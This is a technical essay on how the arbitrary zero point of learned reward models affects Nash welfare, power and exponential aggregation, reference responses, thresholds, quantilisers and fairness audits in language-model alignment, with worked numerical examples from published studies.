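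The bound omits constant factors that can depend on C0. An error in one group's estimated value changes the geometric mean by up to (C0 + bL)/(C0 − bL) times the error, divided by M. If C0 is barely above bL, a small error can have a very large effect. A large C0 avoids this, but then the Nash product ranks options almost as the sum does and gives little extra protection to the worse off.

Zhong and colleagues prove a related guarantee about efficiency. Roughly, no other policy can raise one group's value by more than a certain percentage without lowering another's. That percentage also depends on the constant C0. Going from y2 to y3 raises A's value by 200% when C0 is 0 and by 2% when it is 100.

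In the paper's opening example, half the population values three alternatives at 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 1/2 and 1. The middle alternative has the highest product, 1/4 against 0 for each of the others. Adding the same constant to everybody's rewards preserves this lead of 1/4, because the three alternatives happen to have equal totals. Adding 1 to only the second half's rewards changes the products to 1, 0.75 and 0, so the first alternative wins.

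### Where the features start

Like C0, the origin of the feature vectors is a free choice that affects reward levels in this model. Adding the same vector v to every feature vector leaves the estimated weights unchanged, because the comparisons depend only on differences between feature vectors. But it shifts all of group m's rewards by θ_m · v, an offset that differs between groups.

In the running example, each response can be described by two features, A's original reward and B's original reward, so that y1 is (0, 2), y2 is (1, 1.5) and y3 is (3, 0). A's weights are then (1, 0) and B's are (0, 1). The longest weight vector has length 1 and the longest feature vector has length 3, so C0 must exceed 3. For every such C0, y3 has the highest Nash product.

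If the features are centred so that each averages zero over the three responses, the longest feature vector has length 2.03. C0 can then be 2.5, and the product selects y2. It switches to y3 only when C0 exceeds about 3.67. Centring doesn't change the weights or the comparisons. A developer who sets b and L high to be safe will also need a higher C0, and that alone may make the product select the same response as the sum.

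The formula gives every group a reward of C0 for a response whose features are all zero. Choosing the zero point of the features therefore means choosing a response, possibly one that no model could write, and declaring that all groups value it equally. Zhong and colleagues suggest taking the features from a pretrained model's internal representation of the text, but nothing about pretraining makes a response represented by the zero vector equally good for every group.

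Unlike C0, a shift in the features also affects the maximin version of the algorithm. It can also affect the version that averages the groups' values. The shift adds the same amount to every policy's estimated average, but it changes how far that average falls under the least favourable plausible weights, and the fall can differ between policies. The shift can also change K in the error bound, because K depends on how the features of the best policy's responses compare with the feature differences in the data.

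Adding a constant also weakens one of the main arguments for Nash welfare. Zhong and colleagues favour it partly because multiplying one group's utilities by a positive number doesn't change the choice, so no group dominates by having larger numbers. But if B's members begin to choose more consistently and B's learned weights double, C0 doesn't double with them, so the choice can change. With C0 at 10, the products in the running example are 120, 126.5 and 130, and y3 wins. After B's learned rewards double to 4, 3 and 0, the products are 140, 143 and 130, and y2 wins. Doubling B's constant as well would have kept the choice at y3.

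Zhong and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulation with 24 groups in three clusters, three prompts and nine responses to each, repeating every setting 100 times. With 150 to 3,000 comparisons from the groups that supplied the least data, it came closer to the best Nash welfare than estimating each group separately or pooling everybody into one reward model. The pooled models fell substantially short however much data they received. The same policies from the algorithm also did better than the pooled ones on the sum and on maximin. These results are good reasons to keep groups separate while sharing what they have in common. The simulation can't be used to choose C0 for real people, because its designers specified the true rewards.

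### Power formulas and predicted agreement

Researchers had already applied curved welfare formulas to language models. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) asked small groups of people in Britain to write their opinions on political questions, such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model with 70 billion parameters drafted 16 consensus statements. A reward model used each person's written opinion to predict how much they would agree with each draft, and a welfare formula combined the predictions to choose one statement.

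The formula came from the power, or isoelastic, family, which runs from the plain average (γ = 0) through the geometric mean (γ = 1) towards the lowest value as γ grows. Bakker and colleagues call γ the degree of inequality aversion, but the amount of aversion also depends on where zero is. Adding a constant C makes a group's weight proportional to (v + C)^(−γ). Under y3, B's weight is four times A's when C and γ are both 1. When C is 10, γ must be about 5.3 to give the same ratio. y3 overtakes y2 when C reaches about 0.94 if γ is 1/2, 3 if it is 1 and 7.2 if it is 2.

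Bakker and colleagues assumed "for simplicity" that preferences were measurable on a common scale. Their raw data came closer to supporting this than ordinary comparisons do, because participants rated their agreement from 1 to 7, with 4 marked as neutral. But to train the reward model, the team converted the ratings into pairs and discarded pairs whose ratings differed by a point or less. Someone who rated three statements 7, 5 and 3 therefore supplied the same pairs as someone who rated them 5, 3 and 1, although the second person strongly disagreed with the last statement. The conversion removed the rating levels, which the welfare formula depends on. A model trained on pairs can also output negative scores, for which many power formulas are undefined.

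People preferred the statements chosen by the plain average to those from prompted language models more than 70% of the time. In a further experiment, the team chose statements with the average, the geometric mean and the minimum, then scored each by all three formulas using participants' actual ratings. Each formula's statements were meant to score best by that formula, but none did. The only clear difference was the reverse of what was intended, with statements chosen by the average scoring higher on the minimum than those chosen by the minimum. Bakker and colleagues suggest that choosing by the average already raised the lowest ratings, which left little room for improvement. Misplaced levels could also have contributed, since a wrong offset can make the minimum protect someone who isn't the worst off, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

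### Exponential formulas turn offsets into weights

If γ rises in proportion to C, so that γ = λC, the weights (1 + v/C)^(−γ) approach e^(−λv) as C grows. These are the weights in the exponential family, which a constant added to everybody's rewards doesn't affect. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, combine the rewards of N people with a formula of this kind:

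(1/α) × log[(1/N) × Σ e^(α r_i)]

The result approaches the lowest reward as α goes to minus infinity, equals the plain average when α is 0, and approaches the highest reward as α goes to infinity. Negative values of α (positive values of λ, since α = −λ) therefore favour the worse off. Park and colleagues choose the formula because it satisfies six axioms from social choice theory. One is translation independence, and they point out that the rules used by Zhong and colleagues satisfy scale independence instead.

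Translation independence holds only when the same constant is added to everyone's rewards. If person i has a separate offset c_i, the term e^(α r_i) becomes e^(α c_i) × e^(α r_i), so the offset acts as a weight of e^(α c_i). With α at −1, adding 0.7 to someone's rewards halves their weight, and adding 2.3 cuts it to a tenth. In the running example, the formula selects y2 if the constant added to B's rewards is between about −1.97 and 0.89, y1 if it is below that range, and y3 if it is above.

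Summing the exponentials with equal weights doesn't guarantee that the groups are treated equally, because an unknown offset multiplies each group's weight by an unknown factor. This factor can also vary by prompt. Park and colleagues combine the rewards of each response before averaging over prompts, so one group might count double on medical questions and half on legal ones. Their algorithm subtracts the average combined reward of a reference distribution, but only after applying the curved formula to the rewards, when the offsets have already acted as weights.

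Park and colleagues also propose asking people for probabilities instead of choices. Each person divides 100% among the candidate answers, and a formula pools the divisions. They claim in Theorem 4.3 that pooling gives the same result as combining rewards if people's rewards share a lower bound and follow the usual model of rankings, but this condition isn't strong enough. Both groups in the running example have a lowest reward of 0, but with α at −1 the combined rewards imply probabilities of 25%, 48% and 27% for y1, y2 and y3, while pooling gives 20%, 44% and 36%.

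The results differ because each person's probabilities must sum to one. Converting rewards to probabilities subtracts the logarithm of the sum of e^r over the candidate answers, and this constant is different for A and B. Pooling probabilities therefore sets each group's zero by a convention that depends on which answers are candidates.

For combined rewards, Park and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using separate rewards for accuracy, coverage and coherence, and they show sample outputs for five values of α. The paper's experiments don't provide evidence about the choice of zero between groups.

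### Measuring from a reference response

A developer can remove the offsets before applying a curve by subtracting the reward of a chosen response to the same prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

where σ is the logistic function and r_ref(x) is the reward of a reference response to prompt x. Any offset c(x) appears in both rewards and cancels.

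The formula comes from calling a response good if a person would prefer it to the reference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response is good with probability σ(r − r_ref). Training with a KL penalty multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(u/β). If u is log σ(r − r_ref) and β is 1, the trained model produces what the starting model would have written given that the response is good.

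The slope of this curve is the probability that the person would prefer the reference. It is 1/2 at the reference and approaches 1 far below it and 0 far above it. Wang and colleagues give the example of two responses that beat the reference with probabilities of 99% and 99.9%. With ordinary rewards and β at 1, training multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10. With the transformed rewards, the factor is 1.01.

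One way to combine several reward models is to transform each reward and add the results. If the judgements are independent given the prompt and response, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good in every respect. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness, while another has a 45% chance on helpfulness and a 99% chance on harmlessness. The raw rewards have the same sum for both responses, but the transformed rewards favour the first, which is about 1.8 times as likely to be good in both respects.

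Wang and colleagues combine properties of a response, but the same calculation works for groups of people. For each response, the table gives the probability that a random member of A and a random member of B both prefer it to the reference.

| Reference response | y1 | y2 | y3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 25% | 28% | 11% | y2 |
| y2 | 17% | 25% | 16% | y2 |
| y3 | 4% | 10% | 25% | y3 |

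Adding 3 to B's rewards changes none of these figures. The choice now depends on the reference, which a developer can at least state and defend. The figures still don't show which group is better off, because A and B both score 50% at the reference even if A loves it and B hates it.

Wang and colleagues used several reference points in their experiments, and each gave zero a different meaning. For harmlessness alone, the reference was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that", so a reward above zero meant that the response was more harmless than the refusal. For helpfulness alone, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and used an estimate of the 85th percentile of their rewards. A response with a reward of zero was then better than about 85% of what the starting model writes, but it could still be poor if that model is bad at the task. When they combined the two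 properties, they used the median for both when picking the best of many samples, and raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile for reinforcement learning.

Wang and colleagues chose the higher percentile because it gave helpfulness more influence. A lower reference puts most responses on the flat part of the curve, so training concentrates on the other reward. They say that the references act like the weights in an ordinary sum. If each reward belonged to a group of people, setting different references would be a way to decide how much each group counts.

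The experiments trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model on public data about helpfulness and harmlessness. When each property was trained alone, two automated judges found that the transformed reward produced more wins over the starting model than the raw reward did, at every distance from that model. The transformed reward also reduced known tricks, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to see a professional. When both properties were trained together, it beat the best weighted sum of raw rewards. A win in that test meant exceeding the starting model's median on both properties. The method therefore reached that target, but the test did not measure whether the median is good enough.

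Wang and colleagues also tested zero as the reference for every prompt by applying the log-sigmoid curve to the raw rewards. This performed worse than using untransformed rewards. Subtracting the reference without applying the curve made no difference. They conclude that a constant reference for all prompts is "fundamentally not meaningful", because the reward for each prompt has its own arbitrary offset.

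### A fixed threshold

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, take the opposite approach and use one threshold for all prompts. They start from the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe a person for whom the first loaf of bread matters enormously and the thousandth hardly at all. With threshold τ, penalty β and curvature γ, the transformed reward is

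- [(r − τ + 1)^(1−γ) − 1] / (1 − γ) when r is above τ, or log(r − τ + 1) if γ is 1
- β(r − τ) when r is at or below τ

Here β is a penalty on low rewards, not the KL coefficient. When γ is 1 and every reward is above the threshold τ, adding the transformed rewards is the same as using the Nash product with a constant of 1 − τ. In the running example, a threshold of 0 for both groups selects y2, and any threshold below −2 selects y3. With the threshold at 0, adding 3 to B's rewards also changes the choice to y3.

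Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe τ as the minimum desirable reward. They tried a few values on validation data and chose τ = 0, β = 2 and γ = 1, applying the transformation only to the harmlessness reward. That reward came from an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, so its zero did not correspond to a harmless response or a stock refusal. Retraining the reward model could move the zero without changing any predicted preference.

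The team trained one version of Gemma 2B, a small language model, on the transformed rewards and a second version on the plain sum of the two rewards. A different language model then compared their answers. The transformed version won 75% of the harmlessness comparisons that had a winner and 52% of the helpfulness comparisons. More than half of the harmlessness comparisons were ties, and counting each tie as half a win reduces the 75% to 61%.

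Maura-Rivero and colleagues also report results for other settings, some of which make the improvement hard to attribute to the curve. When γ is 0 and β is 1, both parts of the formula reduce to r − τ, so the transformation only adds a constant and the best policy should stay the same. With those values applied to helpfulness, τ = −5 gave win rates of 47% on harmlessness and 57% on helpfulness, while τ = −3 gave 75% and 52%, the same as the chosen curve. A constant can still affect training, for example while the algorithm is learning what reward to expect, and separate runs differ by chance. Either way, a straight line matched the chosen curve's win rates, so these experiments provide little evidence that a threshold at the reward model's zero marks anything important.

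## Thresholds, satisficing and comparisons of average scores

Developers also use rewards without a welfare formula. They may require every group to get at least a certain reward, stop generating responses once one scores high enough, or check whether a reward model scores one group's prompts higher than another's. These uses compare a reward with a fixed number or with the reward for another prompt or group, so the result can depend on where zero lies.

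### Minimum guarantees

Suppose a developer requires a reward of at least 0.5 for every group, and picks the response with the highest total among those that qualify. In the running example only y2 qualifies, because y1 gives A a reward of 0 and y3 gives B a reward of 0. Adding 1 to B's rewards makes them 3 for y1, 2.5 for y2 and 1 for y3. Then y3 also qualifies, and the developer picks it because its total is 4 and y2's is 3.5. If the developer instead subtracts more than 1 from B's rewards, no response qualifies.

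A numerical floor requires more information than maximin does. Adding 1 to both groups' rewards never changes maximin's choice, but here it makes all three responses qualify, and y3 wins. Like the Nash product, a floor requires knowing where every group's zero is. Ranking the qualifying responses by their sum doesn't remove this requirement, because offsets still change which responses qualify.

The guarantee is weaker if the policy can randomise and only its average has to reach the floor. The best policy then produces y3 two thirds of the time and y2 otherwise. B's average is exactly 0.5, even though y3 is worth 0 to B's members. Each 0.1 added to B's rewards raises the share of y3 by about 7 percentage points, and once 0.5 or more is added, the policy always produces y3.

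### Accepting the first good-enough response

Herbert Simon argued in 1956 that people often settle for an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one, which he called satisficing. Best-of-N sampling, a common technique with language models, generates a fixed number of responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. A satisficing version can save computation by stopping as soon as a response's reward reaches a set threshold.

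The table applies a threshold of 0.5 to four prompts. Each prompt has three responses that the model writes equally often, and the gaps between their rewards are the same as those between A's rewards in the running example.

| Rewards for the three responses | Accepted | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | All three | 1 |
| 0, 1, 3 | The best two | 1.5 |
| −2, −1, 1 | The best one | 3 |
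| −3, −2, 0 | None | Never stops |

Preferences between responses to the same prompt are identical in all four rows, so these comparisons cannot show which row is right. A single threshold is therefore lax on some prompts and strict on others, without any measured reason for the difference.

*Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) calls a fixed threshold "inadequate" for this reason, after finding that the median reward varied widely across 100 prompts. Its algorithm sets a threshold κ for each prompt, the reward that only 1% of the model's responses to that prompt would exceed. It estimates κ by generating a few responses and using the higher-scoring half. It then converts each reward v to 2σ(v − κ), capped at 1, so a response with reward κ gets 1 and a response one unit below gets about 0.54. The algorithm stops when the expected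 improvement from another response no longer justifies generating it. The prompt's offset shifts v and κ equally, so it cancels.

In tests with four language models, two reward models and 200 prompts, a version of this algorithm met demanding quality targets with 15–35% fewer responses than best-of-N. Kalayci and colleagues interpret the converted reward as roughly the probability that a user would accept the response. This interpretation is correct only if users would accept any response in the model's top 1%. If all of a model's responses to a prompt are bad, the algorithm still gives the best of them the maximum score.

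*Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) describes a method that applies a threshold to each segment of a response as the model writes it. The threshold rises towards a target score from a starting point that depends partly on the score of the prompt itself. If the developer uses the same target for every prompt, the starting threshold partly adjusts to the prompt's offset, but the final one doesn't. People's real standards may also differ between prompts. For example, *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) says that people tolerate fewer errors in answers to factual questions than in creative writing.

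### How much score levels vary in practice

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested fixed score thresholds on six reward models and two datasets of responses that people had rated for helpfulness, HelpSteer and HelpSteer2. They set each model's threshold to keep 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer. For five of the six models, the same threshold kept 26–35% of the other half, but 46–60% of HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 may contain better responses, which could explain some of the increase. But differences between prompts accounted for 34–64% of the variation in the models' scores on HelpSteer2, and for almost none of the variation in people's ratings.

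Score levels do carry some information, however. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled the responses to 378 HelpSteer prompts and kept the 30% that each of six models scored highest. On a scale from 0 to 4, people had rated the kept responses 3.20 to 3.33 on average, depending on the model, compared with 2.83 for the whole pool. When they removed the prompt offsets by subtracting from each score the average score of other responses to the same prompt, the average rating of the kept responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points across the six models.

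Three of those models, including the two with the largest falls, had learned only from pairwise comparisons. Those comparisons didn't determine the level of the scores, but in this dataset the levels the models happened to produce carried information about quality. A developer can't count on this without checking it against outside ratings, and testing how well a model ranks responses to one prompt isn't enough. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained their own models, the version that ranked best within prompts (76.1% of pairs correct, against 75.3%) picked worse responses from the pool than a version trained to match each prompt's average rating.

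### Maximising one reward subject to a floor

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing to several rewards at once. Its method, SITAlign, maximises one reward, such as helpfulness, while requiring the average of each of the other rewards to reach a floor. It works while the model is writing and needs no further training. At each step it considers 10 possible next tokens (words or parts of words), estimates the rewards the finished response would get after each one, and makes the tokens with higher estimates more likely. A reward with a floor gets a positive weight in this calculation if it falls short of the floor, and no weight otherwise.

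To show how a developer might choose a floor, the team scored responses to prompts from a safety dataset with a reward model whose scores ran from −36 to 0. They divided this range into six equal bands, with 20 responses in each, and asked GPT-4 which responses were harmless. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the responses that scored at least −12 to be harmless, so the team proposed −12 as the floor.

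This procedure gives the floor of −12 a meaning that comparisons alone could not. If retraining raised all the scores by 5, the same judgements would put the floor at −7. But the 90% comes from only about 40 responses, and it is an average over prompts. If the dataset contained equal numbers of questions about cooking and weapons, the rate could be 99% for cooking and 81% for weapons. The reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, was also one of the three comparison-trained models in *Poolwise*, so nothing in its training required −12 to mean the same thing for different prompts.

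In the main experiments, the team instead based the floor on a 50% win-tie rate, meaning that GPT-4 rated the new response at least as highly as the baseline model's on the constrained property half the time. This corresponded to a floor of −12 for harmlessness and −0.5 for humour. A method that copied the baseline's responses should tie every time and score 100%. The criterion therefore allows responses to be less harmless than the baseline's in half of all cases, whether or not the baseline was harmless enough.

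On the safety prompts, SITAlign's win-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than that of an earlier method that maximises a weighted sum of rewards. With a floor on humour, it was about 10% higher. The earlier method did better on harmlessness and humour, which it continued to maximise. A floor works by changing the weight on each reward, so a weighted sum with less weight on harmlessness might have matched SITAlign. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether SITAlign is a better method or only makes a different trade-off between the rewards.

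SITAlign also depends on zero in a way that a carefully chosen floor can't fix. Adding the same constant to a reward and to its floor shouldn't change anything. But finding the exact weight for each reward would take too long at every token, so the method uses an approximate formula. For a single floor and a KL coefficient of 1, leaving the main reward aside, the formula is

weight = (floor − average reward) / (average of the squared rewards)

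Suppose the estimated rewards of the candidate tokens average −14 with a variance of 4, and the floor is −12. The weight is the gap between the floor and the average, 2, divided by the average square, 196 + 4, which gives 0.01. Adding 14 to the rewards and the floor changes the weight to 2/4, or 0.5. If the estimates follow a bell curve, a weight of 0.5 raises the average by 2 and meets the floor, while a weight of 0.01 raises it by only 0.04. Dividing by the variance instead of the average square would give 0.5 in both cases. One of the paper's theorems also assumes that no reward is negative, but some harmlessness scores are. Adding 36 to the scores and the floor would satisfy the assumption but change the approximate weights.

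### Stopping before a reward misleads

A threshold can also serve as a target that training should reach but not pass. As a policy earns more reward from an imperfect reward model, the quality of its responses first improves and then declines. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) use the term "proxy point" for the reward at which quality peaks, and they train the policy to stop there.

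Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using two rewards. METEOR measures how closely a reply's wording matches a reference reply, and an intent score measures whether the two replies have the same purpose, such as asking a question. The researchers used an average of other automated text measures in place of human judgement. They first trained policies on one reward at a time and recorded how quality rose and then fell as that reward increased. They then fitted a surface to these results to find the best pair of reward values, which differed from the two separate peaks because the rewards are correlated.

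The most successful version kept the policy as close as possible to the original model while holding both rewards at their proxy points. A reward below its target gained weight during training, and a reward above it could get a negative weight. By the end of training, this version produced better text than maximising a weighted sum, even though the researchers tuned the sum's weights with as many preliminary runs. Lowering both targets by 10% made quality improve faster at first but level off sooner, and raising them by 10% also reduced quality.

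These targets rest on outside evidence of where quality peaks, and neither reward was a Bradley–Terry score. METEOR has a real zero, where no words match, so "10% lower" describes a definite change. For a learned reward, the size of that change depends on where zero is set. Ten percent of a threshold of −12 is 1.2 units, but if a developer adds 36 to every score, the same threshold becomes 24 and ten percent of it is 2.4 units.

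*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports a later test of this approach with a learned reward model, using the most conservative proxy point from several runs. Adding a constant to all the scores would do no harm there, because the proxy point would move by the same amount. But changing the mix of prompts could move the policy's average reward past the target without any change in the responses, because that average includes the prompts' average offset. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes another approach, which is to monitor for signs of over-optimisation and stop training early.

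### Sampling from the top fraction

A quantiliser limits optimisation without using a threshold score. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the idea in a paper, and MIRI's announcement of it, *New paper* (2015), describes quantilisers as a safer alternative to maximising. A q-quantiliser ranks possible actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as a language model's usual responses. A developer could approximate one by generating 100 responses, ranking them and choosing at random among the best 10.

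If the reference model writes y1, y2 and y3 equally often and q is 1/2, A's quantiliser produces y3 two thirds of the time and y2 one third of the time. Any change to the rewards that preserves their order, such as adding a constant or doubling them, leaves these probabilities the same. Percentiles can also replace a minimum guarantee. If a response must be in the top two thirds of each group's ranking, only y2 qualifies, whatever constant is added to each group's rewards.

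Quantilisers limit harm because they never make any response more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The expected total of any harms the reward model has missed is therefore at most 1/q times its usual level, or ten times when q is 1/10. Because this limit is a ratio, harm needs a real zero, such as the result of doing nothing, but the rewards don't need one. The guarantee also assumes, as *when to use quantilization* points out, that whatever the score leaves out is never a benefit.

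A quantiliser gives up the ability to reject every response, because some response is always in the top half, even if a person would prefer no answer to any of them. Deciding whether to answer at all requires a meaningful zero. Suppose the reward model overrates the reference model's responses by at most 0.5 on average. With q at 1/2, A's quantiliser at most doubles the probability of any response, so it can at most double the average overrating, to 1. Its average reward is 2.33, which leaves a guaranteed value of 1.33. If zero is the value of giving no answer, the system should answer. Subtracting 2 from all of A's rewards lowers the guaranteed value to −0.67, so the developer can no longer be sure that answering is better than staying silent. Both versions fit A's comparisons equally well. A developer who wants the system to stay silent when every response is bad therefore needs other evidence,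 such as a learned threshold for acceptability or a separate model of harm whose sign is meaningful.

### Auditing average rewards

Some researchers test reward models for fairness by comparing average rewards across groups. In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) observe that people in different groups often ask different questions. An audit that changes only "he" to "she" in a prompt would miss unfairness that arises from those differences. They define a reward model as fair if its average reward is about the same for every group, provided that the material it scores is equally good.

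They used eight academic fields as groups, including physics, economics and quantitative biology, and collected 2,000 paper titles with their abstracts from each. Each prompt was a request to write an abstract for a given title, and the response was the paper's real abstract. Because experts had written all the abstracts, the researchers assumed that a fair model would give every field the same average score. They tested eight reward models that had performed well on RewardBench, a standard benchmark.

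In all eight reward models, average scores differed by more than chance would explain for at least 23 of the 28 possible pairs of fields. The reported statistics imply that the field accounted for about 3% to 18% of the variation in scores, depending on the model. Five models' patterns across fields correlated at 0.82 or more with that of Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, the top model on the benchmark, while the other two correlated negatively with it. Song and colleagues suggest that similar training data and algorithms may explain the agreement. Three of the five models also have developers in common, so their results are not independent.

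Song and colleagues also conclude that better reward models are fairer, because the two highest-ranked models had the smallest normalised gaps. They calculated this gap by subtracting the lowest field's average from the highest field's and dividing by the overall average. Dividing by the average makes sense only if the scores have a meaningful zero. If two fields average 1 and 2, the gap is 67% of the mean. Adding 8.5 to every score reduces it to 10%, and subtracting 3 makes it −67%. The published gaps run from −111.52% to 262.89%. The highest average minus the lowest can't be negative, so a negative gap means the overall average was negative.

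The F-statistic, which compares the variation between fields with the variation within them, stays the same if a constant is added to all the scores or their unit changes. By this measure, ArmoRM, ranked second on the benchmark, was the most even of the eight models, but Nemotron was the second least even. The claim that better models are fairer therefore depends largely on where each model's zero happened to be.

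### A gap made only of offsets

Even a measure that stays the same when one constant is added to every score can't remove offsets that differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose one reward model gives the following scores for every title in two fields, where "poor abstract" means a badly written alternative to the real one.

| | Real abstract | Poor abstract | Probability of preferring the real one |
|---|---|---|---|
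| Physics titles | 1 | −1 | 88% |
| Economics titles | 3 | 1 | 88% |

An audit of the real abstracts shows a gap of 2 in favour of economics, but the model distinguishes good abstracts from poor ones equally well in both fields. Subtracting 2 from every economics score closes the gap and leaves every comparison between responses to the same title unchanged. Adding more titles to the audit would make the gap more statistically significant, but the gap would still consist entirely of offsets.

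Since offsets don't change the best policy, the gap is no evidence that a model trained on these scores would serve physicists worse.

When each group has its own reward model, the gap means even less. In the running example, the three responses have an average reward of 1.33 for A and 1.17 for B, so A seems slightly better served, but adding 3 to B's rewards reverses this. The gap depends on where each model's zero fell, not on different questions, since both groups are judging the same responses. The comparison that Mukherjee and colleagues made between a majority and a minority has the same weakness.

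An audit of one shared model at least describes software that somebody may use. That network gives economics abstracts higher scores, even if the comparisons don't determine the difference, and any program that uses the scores as levels will pass the difference on. If a developer selects training data by keeping every response with a score of at least 2, this cutoff keeps all of the example's real economics abstracts and discards all of its real physics abstracts. The difference could also affect which answers a company flags as weak for human review, or which questions it sends to a more expensive model.

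The models in the study by Song and colleagues repeatedly put eight fields in the same order, which would be unlikely if the levels came from independent random constants. The levels therefore probably have a systematic cause, such as shared training data or a preference for a certain length or style of writing. An audit can detect such a pattern and prompt a search for its cause.

To judge whether the pattern is unfair, an auditor needs evidence of response quality from outside the reward model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the average scores of different prompts on HelpSteer correlated with people's average ratings at 0.40 to 0.58. Part of a gap between fields could therefore reflect real differences in how clear or complete the abstracts are. Expert authorship doesn't rule this out, but independent ratings of abstracts from each field could test it. If equally rated abstracts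 from two fields still got different scores, the auditor would have found a fault in any system that applies one threshold to both.

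## Fixing zero with outside options, labels and ratings

An annotator who picks the better of two medical answers may think both are dangerous, but an ordinary comparison doesn't record that. If the annotator can also choose "none of these", label each answer safe or unsafe, or rate it out of five, the data contain some information about absolute quality, which a developer can use to set zero.

### Choosing none of the responses

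Economists call the alternative of taking nothing on offer the outside option. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* adds it to preference data, using a model of choice from the economist Daniel McFadden that extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two alternatives. Let R(y) be the reward of response y minus the value of taking none. The probability that a person chooses y is then

P(y) = e^R(y) / (1 + the sum of e^R over all the responses shown)

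The 1 belongs to the outside option, because its own reward is 0 and e^0 is 1. The probability of choosing none is therefore 1 divided by the same total. Dividing P(y) by P(none) cancels the total and leaves e^R(y), so

R(y) = log(P(y) / P(none))

The reward is now the log-odds of choosing the response over "none". It is positive if people choose the response more often than "none", and negative if they choose it less often. Training works as before, with "none" as one more possible choice.

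Suppose members of group B can choose y1, y3 or neither. The table shows what they would choose if B's original rewards measured value relative to having no answer, and what they would choose if the rewards with 3 added measured it instead.

| B's rewards relative to no answer | y1 | y3 | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2 and 0) | 79% | 11% | 11% |
| With 3 added (5 and 3) | 88% | 12% | 0.6% |

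Ordinary comparisons can't distinguish the two rows, because y1 beats y3 by about 7.4 to 1 in both. The refusal rates in the last column differ, so they can be used to check which rewards are right. If 11% of choices are refusals, the original rewards are right, and B's members are on average indifferent between y3 and no answer.

Rare refusals make the estimate less certain. In 1,000 choices, B's members would refuse about 107 times in the first row and about 6 times in the second. The standard error of y1's reward would be about 0.1 in the first row and 0.4 in the second.

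Annotators can refuse on every prompt, so the method sets a zero for each prompt separately. This removes the unknown constant c(x) but doesn't put different prompts on a common scale of benefit. Two responses with a reward of 1 beat having no answer by the same margin, yet having no answer matters much more for a question about an overdose than for one about a film.

The formula also assumes that whatever makes a person like one response more than expected is unrelated to what makes them like another. Suppose half the annotators would take a response over nothing, so its reward is 0, and the developer shows them two near-copies of it. The formula predicts that a third will choose neither. But anyone who rejects one copy will reject the other, so half still choose neither and a quarter choose each copy. The fitted reward is then log(25/50), or −0.69, which makes a borderline response look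 unacceptable. The paper describes the assumption as tolerable in its own setting, but says that tasks with closely related alternatives need a richer model.

A developer can also misplace the zero by rebalancing the data. Say annotators choose "none" 10% of the time and each of two responses 45% of the time, and the developer resamples the data until each choice makes up a third. Every reward then falls by about 1.5, by a result the paper takes from Manski and Lerman (1977). Rebalancing is routine for many classifiers, but here it changes how often "none" appears in the data, which is the evidence about where zero lies.

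### Stopping at an acceptable response

Best-of-N sampling always returns a response, even if all N are bad. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* instead generates responses in small batches, checks the best one so far against a threshold after each batch, and stops if it passes. If nothing passes before the budget runs out, the system can return its best attempt or decline to answer, for example by passing a customer's question to a human.

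A threshold of zero becomes too lenient as the number of responses grows, because the highest score often belongs to a response that the reward model overrates. Suppose 97% of a model's responses to a difficult prompt score below zero. A single response passes 3% of the time, but the best of 32 passes 62% of the time (1 − 0.97^32). The paper's cautious setting raises the threshold until the best of N passes only as often as a single response would at zero. It calibrates this threshold on difficult prompts, where statistical tests indicate that fewer than 5% of responses are acceptable. In the experiment, the threshold was 0.60 after 16 responses and 0.75 after 32. A faster setting keeps the threshold at zero.

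The experiment used Gemma 3 270M, a small language model tuned to continue film reviews positively, and a simulated annotator instead of people. A sentiment classifier scored each continuation from −1 to 1. For each choice, the annotator took two continuations and an outside option scored 0, added random noise to all three scores, and picked the highest. The reward model learned from 10,000 such choices. The table compares ordinary best-of-32 with the two settings, each using up to two batches of 16.

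| | Best of 32 | Cautious setting | Fast setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable responses accepted | 210 | 63 | 225 |
| Acceptable responses rejected | 74 | 548 | 73 |
| Share of unacceptable responses accepted | 54.1% | 15.8% | 54.0% |
| Share of acceptable responses accepted | 95.4% | 65.7% | 95.4% |

With ordinary sampling, false acceptances rose from 104 with one response to 210 with 32. The cautious setting cut them by 70%, the paper's headline result, but it also rejected 474 more acceptable responses, about three for every false acceptance it prevented. That might suit a medical service with staff who can take over, but it would be a serious drawback for a system with no fallback. The fast setting reduced the average time from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds and slightly increased false acceptances.

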